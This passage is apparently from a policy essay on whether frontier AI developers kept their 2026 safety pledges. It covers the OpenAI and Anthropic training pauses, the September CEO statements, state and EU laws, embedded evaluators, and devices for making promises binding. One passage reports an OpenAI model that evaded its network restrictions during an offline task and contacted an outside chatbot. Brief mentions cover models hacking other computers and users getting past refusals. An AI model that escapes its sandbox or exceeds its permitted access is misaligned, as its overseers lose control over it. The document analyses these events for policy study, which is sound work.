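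An earlier promise probably required some of OpenAI's pause. Sam Altman said the pause was in line with OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' abilities outran its ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Whether OpenAI did enough depends on how one reads its statement that Astra "may" have reached the critical level. If that was enough to trigger the promise, OpenAI was required to pause development, and it paused only some of it. If it wasn't enough, OpenAI acted before it had to. The cautious verdict is "kept in part", though a more generous reader could defend "kept".

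OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" but didn't put a figure on either. It estimated that closer monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Experts told Forlini that investigating the hack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, but that expense is separate from the cost of the pause. Outsiders don't know when the largest run would otherwise have begun, so they can't tell how long OpenAI delayed it.

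OpenAI had other reasons to pause besides its promise. Its models had just broken into other people's computers, and customers and officials might not have accepted less than two weeks of repairs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also said it would change the framework on the day it described the pause. The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to rewrite their rules at about the time those rules began to matter.

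In August, OpenAI promised that staff would pause whatever had caused a top-priority alert if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to be searching for information offline got around its network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic cutoff failed and that staff stopped the run two and a half hours after getting the alert. If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by two hours, about a month after announcing it.

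OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. This was broader than the August pause. The company explained that its argument for the safety of the work had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet, which turned out to be false. No danger threshold prompted the pause. OpenAI set conditions for resuming but no length, so the announcement doesn't indicate how much the pause would set the company back. Still, the company stopped valuable work because a specific safety claim had failed, which is roughly what pause pledges were meant to achieve.

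### The September statements and Anthropic's delay

On 12 September, between these two pauses, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace. No earlier promise required them to, and their statements went further than their companies' previous positions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of a pause in the first half of 2026, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries all stopped at once on terms that everyone could verify.

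Amodei's September plan has three stages, as Alberto summarizes it. Companies first admit outside evaluators, then developers in democratic countries coordinate, and finally governments, including China's, reach some agreement. Amodei set a limit on the second stage, writing that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would pull ahead. He would therefore support less of a slowdown as that lead shrinks.

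Developers give up very little by making these statements. Berkowitz reported one possible exception, Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Companies put off share sales for many reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced this decision.

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale and filed its prospectus on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded from the prospectus that the company would let evaluators in but otherwise wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. However, Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had already delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, and warned that such delays could cost it revenue and let rivals get ahead.

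On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety and security still weren't good enough. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work from teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time.

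The Responsible Scaling Policy did not oblige Anthropic to delay its next model. The September essay created an expectation that the company would slow down somehow, but set no dates. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, yet in the autumn it delayed the model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" in such a close race. Tech Trenches counters that the products customers pay for arrived on time, with new Claude models on 22 September and 9 November. Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay also changed between the two announcements. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the reason given in the prospectus was to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. By the end of November, Amodei also cited the need to make the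 model's behavior safer. Both reasons may have been true all along, but a company would want to protect its intellectual property even if it did not care about safety.

METR's estimate helps show how much the delay matters. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as a year ago, and made no progress during the six weeks, then over a full year it would make less progress than it could have without the delay, but still almost 1.8 times as much as the year before.

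An earlier, less publicized case may have involved a greater sacrifice. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Withholding a finished model is a different kind of restraint from not training one, but rivals could still use those four months to catch up. Anthropic began holding the model back in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause.

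Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps design the next one.

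No earlier promise required this rule either, and it shouldn't slow Anthropic much. If the company finished such a model every three months, the rule would apply about 15 percent of the time, and researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the same rate of release, that would cover between two-thirds and nearly all of the time before the next model, so a new model would have little chance to help build its successor. Anthropic's own rule is much less strict than the one it recommends for everybody, though a company that waited 90 days alone would be taking a far bigger risk.

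Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic follows the rule. The rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. This will often be unclear, because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The rule should count as untested until Anthropic reports applying it to a particular model.

The November essay also contains a new promise to stop. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the 2023 pledge, this promise doesn't specify tests, levels or safeguards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei would recognize that moment or why he would then stop.

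### Who gains from going slower

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture deserves a proper answer, because most of the people calling for a slower race are leading it. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other developers will struggle to catch up. If so, neither company would lose much if both slowed down. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing restraint could also be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

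Some details of Amodei's proposals count against the charge. The proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden a small start-up. They would also let officials block Anthropic's own training runs, and would leave the company liable for harm it caused through carelessness even if it had obeyed every rule. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably have asked for something else. However, a rule that made every company wait would most benefit whichever one was ahead when it took effect.

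Anthropic's promise to slow down is more credible if slowing down would benefit the company. But a promise that serves Anthropic's interests isn't evidence that it would make a sacrifice.

Critics have pointed to Anthropic's share price as proof that there was no sacrifice. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45. At the valuation reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, that added roughly $260 billion to the company's value.

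The rise in the share price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Investors had also known about the delay since October, so they should already have taken most of its cost into account. They may also have liked Amodei's statement in the essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. The rise probably shows only that the delay's expected cost was too small to outweigh the other reasons to buy.

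Other critics think the companies are offering too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Restraint before anyone has won

In 2026, developers' promises were a poor guide to what they did. OpenAI paused under a policy that called for a pause, while Anthropic delayed a model after scrapping the policy that might have required the delay. Two companies over a few months are a very small sample, but their conduct suggests that recent accidents, worried staff and the prospect of new laws may influence a developer at least as much as its published rules. The only promise that four leading developers clearly would not keep was an unqualified promise to stop alone.

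All of these delays were also short compared with the leads involved. A company that is a few months ahead and delays by six weeks still expects to be in the race. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer accept a delay that it expected would make it lose the lead permanently, though the original pledge could have required one.

The record is even weaker evidence of how a developer with a decisive advantage would behave, and it could mislead in either direction. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because careless rivals would overtake it. A company that nobody could overtake would not have that excuse and could spend a year on safety, so it might find promises to take care easier to keep. But it would also have much less to fear from customers, regulators and departing staff, who have probably contributed a lot to the restraint seen so far. Whether it kept promises to share power or accept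 outside control would then depend mainly on what its leaders wanted.

In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If it succeeds first, a lead of months could grow quickly. The only rule Anthropic has announced specifically for that moment is an experimental 14-day wait.

If a developer follows Amodei's old plan to spend part of a lead on safety, its pauses should get longer as its lead grows. People could check this before anyone has won the race. If a company pulled well ahead and still paused for only 14 days, that would be a strong sign that it had never been waiting for a bigger lead.

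## Arrangements meant to make promises binding

A racer that expects to win can arrange things in advance so that keeping its promise will still be in its interest or breaking it will be impossible. Patell and Guest sort such arrangements by when the promiser takes a loss and whether that loss depends on what it does later. Halcyon's case illustrates how the arrangements differ. After victory, keeping its promise to hospitals was worth 60, while breaking it was worth 90 even after subtracting a penalty of 10.

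| What Halcyon does before it wins | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it | Result | Result if victory multiplies its payoffs by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60 | 90 | Broken | Broken |
| Spends 35 on a gesture of goodwill | 25 | 55 | Broken | Broken |
| Accepts an extra penalty of 35 for a breach | 60 | 55 | Kept | Broken |
| Deposits 35, which it gets back by keeping its word | 60 | 55 | Kept | Broken |
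| Makes a breach impossible | 60 | None | Kept | Kept |

The deposit is safer than the penalty, even though the figures are the same, because a third party already holds the deposit. A penalty works only if someone is still willing and able to impose it after Halcyon has won.

### Sacrifices that an impostor would also make

The gesture of goodwill fails because Halcyon has lost the 35 whatever it does next. Economists call this a sunk cost. For example, a state might spend billions on safety research to show its rivals that it means well. If it promises to keep spending for years regardless of what else it does, Patell and Guest call the later payments installment costs, which have the same flaw.

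Such a sacrifice could still be informative if only sincere actors were willing to make it, but aggressive actors may be willing to sacrifice more. Suppose a rival will attack a rising state unless something reassures it, and an attack would leave the rising state with a payoff of 20. If it avoids the attack, a restrained state will get 60 and an aggressive one 90. The restrained state would give up as much as 40 to win its rival's trust, and the aggressive state would give up as much as 70. The aggressive state would therefore match any sacrifice the restrained state was willing to make, and would gain more by doing so.

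Patell and Guest accept that a sunk cost may help a little, because voters may be angrier about a broken promise if they have already paid for it. The AI companies' voluntary pauses in 2026 were also sunk costs. The pauses may be some evidence of the companies' present aims, but they don't reduce what either company would gain by breaking a promise later.

### Penalties that work during the race

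A penalty that falls only on those who break a promise reduces what they gain by breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams can agree to such penalties in advance. Two teams compete for a prize of 10,000, which takes about 100 steps to win. A team can take precautions, which slightly reduce its payoff at each step, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

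If the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and ignoring small costs and earnings along the way, two careful teams each make 50 per step on average. A reckless team makes 75 against a careful one, which gets nothing, while two reckless teams make 37.5 each. Both teams would therefore be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to rush. With the other numbers unchanged, they face this conflict whenever the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. At lower risks, they do better if both are reckless, and at higher risks, caution prevails without intervention.

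Han and colleagues then let the teams agree beforehand to be careful. The agreement holds only if both sign. If one cheats, the other can slow it down but loses some speed itself. Nobody punishes a team that refuses to sign, but teams that honor agreements skip their own precautions when they race against it. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing best.

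The teams that signed, kept their word and punished cheats did best when the risk was in the lower part of the conflict range. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams that signed and then cheated also survived. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats. Punishing every reckless team, whether or not it had promised anything, suppressed risk-taking even where taking risks would have benefited the teams.

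That last result depends on an assumption that fits AI poorly. In the model, the only harm from a disaster is that the reckless team loses its winnings, so a 30 percent risk can be good for everyone. If a disaster could kill bystanders, a low-risk team that declined to sign would look much less innocent. The penalty, which cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, is also severe in the middle of a race but has no effect once the cheat has finished.

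### A promise to share the winnings

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a promise that would take effect only after someone had won the race. Under their windfall clause, an AI company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large relative to world economic output. Suppose a company promises half of all annual profit above 1 percent of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. With a profit of $2 trillion, the company would owe $400 billion.

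Most companies that signed would never owe anything, so the promise is cheap to make. It might also make the race slightly less intense, because winning would be less valuable and losing less harmful.

A company could make the clause enforceable by signing a contract with a charity or public fund that would have the right to sue. Han and colleagues say that this would require a lot of legal infrastructure, and that ordinary contracts could enforce the safety agreements they propose. They may be too optimistic about ordinary contracts, since a court could check a company's accounts more easily than it could judge whether its engineers had been careful.

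A company could still avoid paying by reinvesting everything and reporting no profit, or by putting its best AI in a separate firm that had never signed. It could also renegotiate before it owed anything, much as OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns. A company that earned more than 1 percent of the world's output would be hard to beat in court, and it could offer officials well-paid jobs after they left government. A government strong enough to enforce the clause could probably tax the company anyway, so the clause would most help people in other countries, who have no claim on those taxes.

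### Laws that companies can rewrite

Several American states have made companies' own safety promises legally binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need an official's approval.

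The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise in its framework or letting it lapse without notice, but allows the company to revise the promise openly. Anthropic could have put its pledge to pause in its legal framework and still dropped it in February 2026, as long as it posted a reason.

The pledge was never in the document Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that document was a separate and much thinner framework, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and so has an interest in finding fault. But companies have a clear incentive to promise less once breaking a promise carries a penalty.

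Companies also interpret their own rules. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the rule wasn't meant for coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as highly capable at hacking. The company acknowledged in its safety report that the safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

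Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The law also yields to federal law and to any federal contract whose terms strictly conflict with it. A developer far ahead of its rivals would probably be working closely with the federal government, which could then release it from its duties under the law. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

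SB 53 may do more good by informing people than by punishing companies. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company could gain a large lead without releasing anything. They are also barred from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies and say it should not be the final policy.

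New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, treats rewriting the same way. The law firm Davis Polk notes that companies that materially change their framework must republish it with a justification. Before the law was final, legislators cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the act also lets a new state office make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so New York may be able to tighten its requirements without a new law.

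Illinois goes further and requires independent audits, starting in 2028. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during negotiations in which industry was heavily involved. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company has followed its own standards, so a company that weakened its framework before the audit could pass. Audits could still catch a company that keeps an impressive framework but ignores it.

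The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks say. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can show that they are doing so. Developers who follow the code are expected to explain any change to their framework and send the new version to the European Commission, which can decide that it doesn't satisfy the act.

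Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The maximum fine would grow with the winner's revenue, unlike California's million-dollar fine, but it would not deter a winner that no longer cared about selling in Europe.

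### Evaluators inside the companies

Officials and the public can react to a breach only if they learn of it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

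Anthropic has thus largely kept the promise in Amodei's September essay for one evaluator, but less fully for others. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of a company risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would offer "employee-like access" too, but the agreements it announced on 16 November with four organizations are narrower. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

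Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Altman's promise counts as partly kept. thezvi thinks the agreements may well satisfy OpenAI's separate commitment to independent assessment, made in an accord with the White House.

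UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The arrangement is weaker than that, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can fine or close the bank, and the bank can't choose or remove its examiner. METR can only publish what it finds. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, however, people would notice, and that might be a useful warning.

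Evaluators also need time and skill. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If one company's models pulled far ahead, outsiders might need those same models to understand them.

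### Dividing power inside the winner

The best-known evidence that institutions can bind a powerful actor comes from seventeenth-century England. Its kings borrowed heavily and repaid unreliably. In 1672, Charles II stopped payment on most of what he owed London's bankers. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament met every year and controlled taxation, and kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that these changes made the government's promises to lenders credible. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s.

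Later researchers have disputed what the interest rates show. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the 1688 revolution, rose with wars, and moved with Dutch rates. If lenders had trusted the new institutions from the start, rates should have fallen sooner. Gregory Clark found no sign in the returns on land and other private investments that the revolution made property safer. David Stasavage argued that the government's credit depended on which party held power, and was better under the Whigs, who had closer ties to its creditors.

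The growth in borrowing is harder to dismiss, although war with France and higher taxes also help explain it. The critics have weakened the claim that a change of rules quickly reassured everybody, but it may still be true that Parliament could restrain the king when its members wanted to and he needed them.

William III needed Parliament because he couldn't pay for his war without its taxes, and its members had just helped to replace a king. Charles I had used other sources of money to govern without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots cost more than he could raise alone. Juntas that depended on foreign aid were in a position like William's, because they needed the governments that provided it. A government whose AI could do the work of its taxpayers, soldiers and officials would be closer to Charles I in peacetime, when he could manage without Parliament's money.

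Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by giving Congress more control over a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by automated weapons might fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

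AI companies have tried to divide power too. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. But only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue directors for neglecting the company's mission. They must hold at least 2 percent of the company or, once it is listed, either that or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. In 2023, the company said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's Foundation has similar power to appoint directors.

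Because such a body sits inside the company, winning the race wouldn't weaken it the way it would weaken customers and competitors. But it needs people to carry out its orders. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 and lost the ensuing dispute when employees sided with him. If AI did most of a company's work, the outcome of such a dispute might depend on who controlled the computers.

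### Promises that depend on a rival

Rivals can also try to make each other keep their promises. In Han and colleagues' model, the teams that do best are careful only with partners who have signed a safety commitment, which gives others a reason to sign. Signatories who cheat must also pay a penalty. AI companies' safety policies contain similar conditional clauses, but no company has agreed to pay anything if it cheats.

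The United States and China have even fewer ways to enforce promises to each other. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither accepted inspections. The promise is believable mainly because no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each side would probably keep it even if the other didn't. A promise to slow down AI development would be much harder to believe, because the side that cheated might win the race.

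Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, because a country gives up nothing by making them. But they think regular meetings can help with type shift, where a country's aims change, because a rival that keeps talking to American officials gets new evidence about their aims. If one country pulled far ahead, the other could stop restraining itself, but that would do little harm to a leader that no longer needed its rival's restraint. The country that was behind could also threaten nuclear retaliation, as long as its weapons could survive an attack and reach their targets.

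### Deposits that a cheat would lose

A winner that needs nobody's cooperation might still care about property that someone else holds. In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its word. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising ways to make a state's restraint believable, because the deposit can be as large as necessary and the penalty doesn't depend on anyone being outraged.

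Requiring a state to put down a deposit, which it loses if it breaks a promise not to attack, has three difficulties. If the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. If the deposit is small enough for politicians to accept, a country enriched by AI might be willing to lose it. And a state strong enough to overpower its rivals may be strong enough to take the deposit back by force.

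The owner could address the first difficulty by depositing something it can keep using. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the chips would remain productive. Patell and Guest suggest addressing the second difficulty by increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or by depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The threat of theft is harder to address, though a host that could destroy the chips immediately would force an attacker to strike two targets simultaneously.

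No country has tried this with AI. It would also require enormous trust in the host, which could steal the chips itself or give in to pressure from the other side.

### Removing the option altogether

The strongest arrangement, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, leaves the winner unable to break its promise. If a state could prove that none of its AI systems would ever help it overpower another country, rivals wouldn't need to know anything about its leaders. The promise would hold no matter who governed or how much they stood to gain by breaking it.

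A state could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them for conquest. Developers cannot currently do either reliably. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. Even a model without dangerous abilities might speed up ordinary research that leads to a decisive weapon.

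The guarantee would also have to carry over to later models, because a system that refused to help with conquest might still help build a successor that didn't. It would therefore have to work only on systems that had the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because people need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

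To verify all this, rivals would then need to inspect the known systems closely, without learning enough to copy them, and satisfy themselves that no secret systems existed. Ruling out secret systems would be hard, and could mean tracking most of a country's computing power.

A more limited version would apply to weapons. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield", a defensive system that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest note that even an imperfect shield could help. If a first strike would probably fail and defense would probably work, a rival would have much less to fear. But the shield's reliability would depend on how its software identifies an attack, and its owner would write that software.

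### Who could still act

| Arrangement | Who can respond to a breach now | Who could respond if the promiser were far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between racers with penalties | The other racer, or a court | A court, if the winner still obeys it |
| Windfall clause | The beneficiary, through a court | Courts and tax officials in countries where the winner keeps its assets |
| California and New York laws | The state's attorney general | The same official, unless Washington intervenes |
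| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, while the winner wants European customers |
| Embedded evaluators | Anyone with power who reads their reports | Very few people, unless the warning came early |
| Company trust or foundation | Trustees and directors | The same people, if staff and machines follow their orders |
| Promise between the United States and China | The other country | The other country, if it can still retaliate |
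| Chips held abroad | The host country | The host, if it acts before the winner does |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Nobody needs to | Nobody needs to, unless the winner can undo it |

Patell and Guest recommend using several measures together, since none of those available soon would be enough alone. A winner with a 70 percent chance of getting past each of four independent obstacles would have about a 24 percent chance of getting past all four. Real obstacles wouldn't be independent, because a company that could defy a court could probably also shut out its evaluators and outvote its trustees. A second obstacle therefore adds most when it relies on different people from the first, as with a prosecutor in California and chips in a foreign country.
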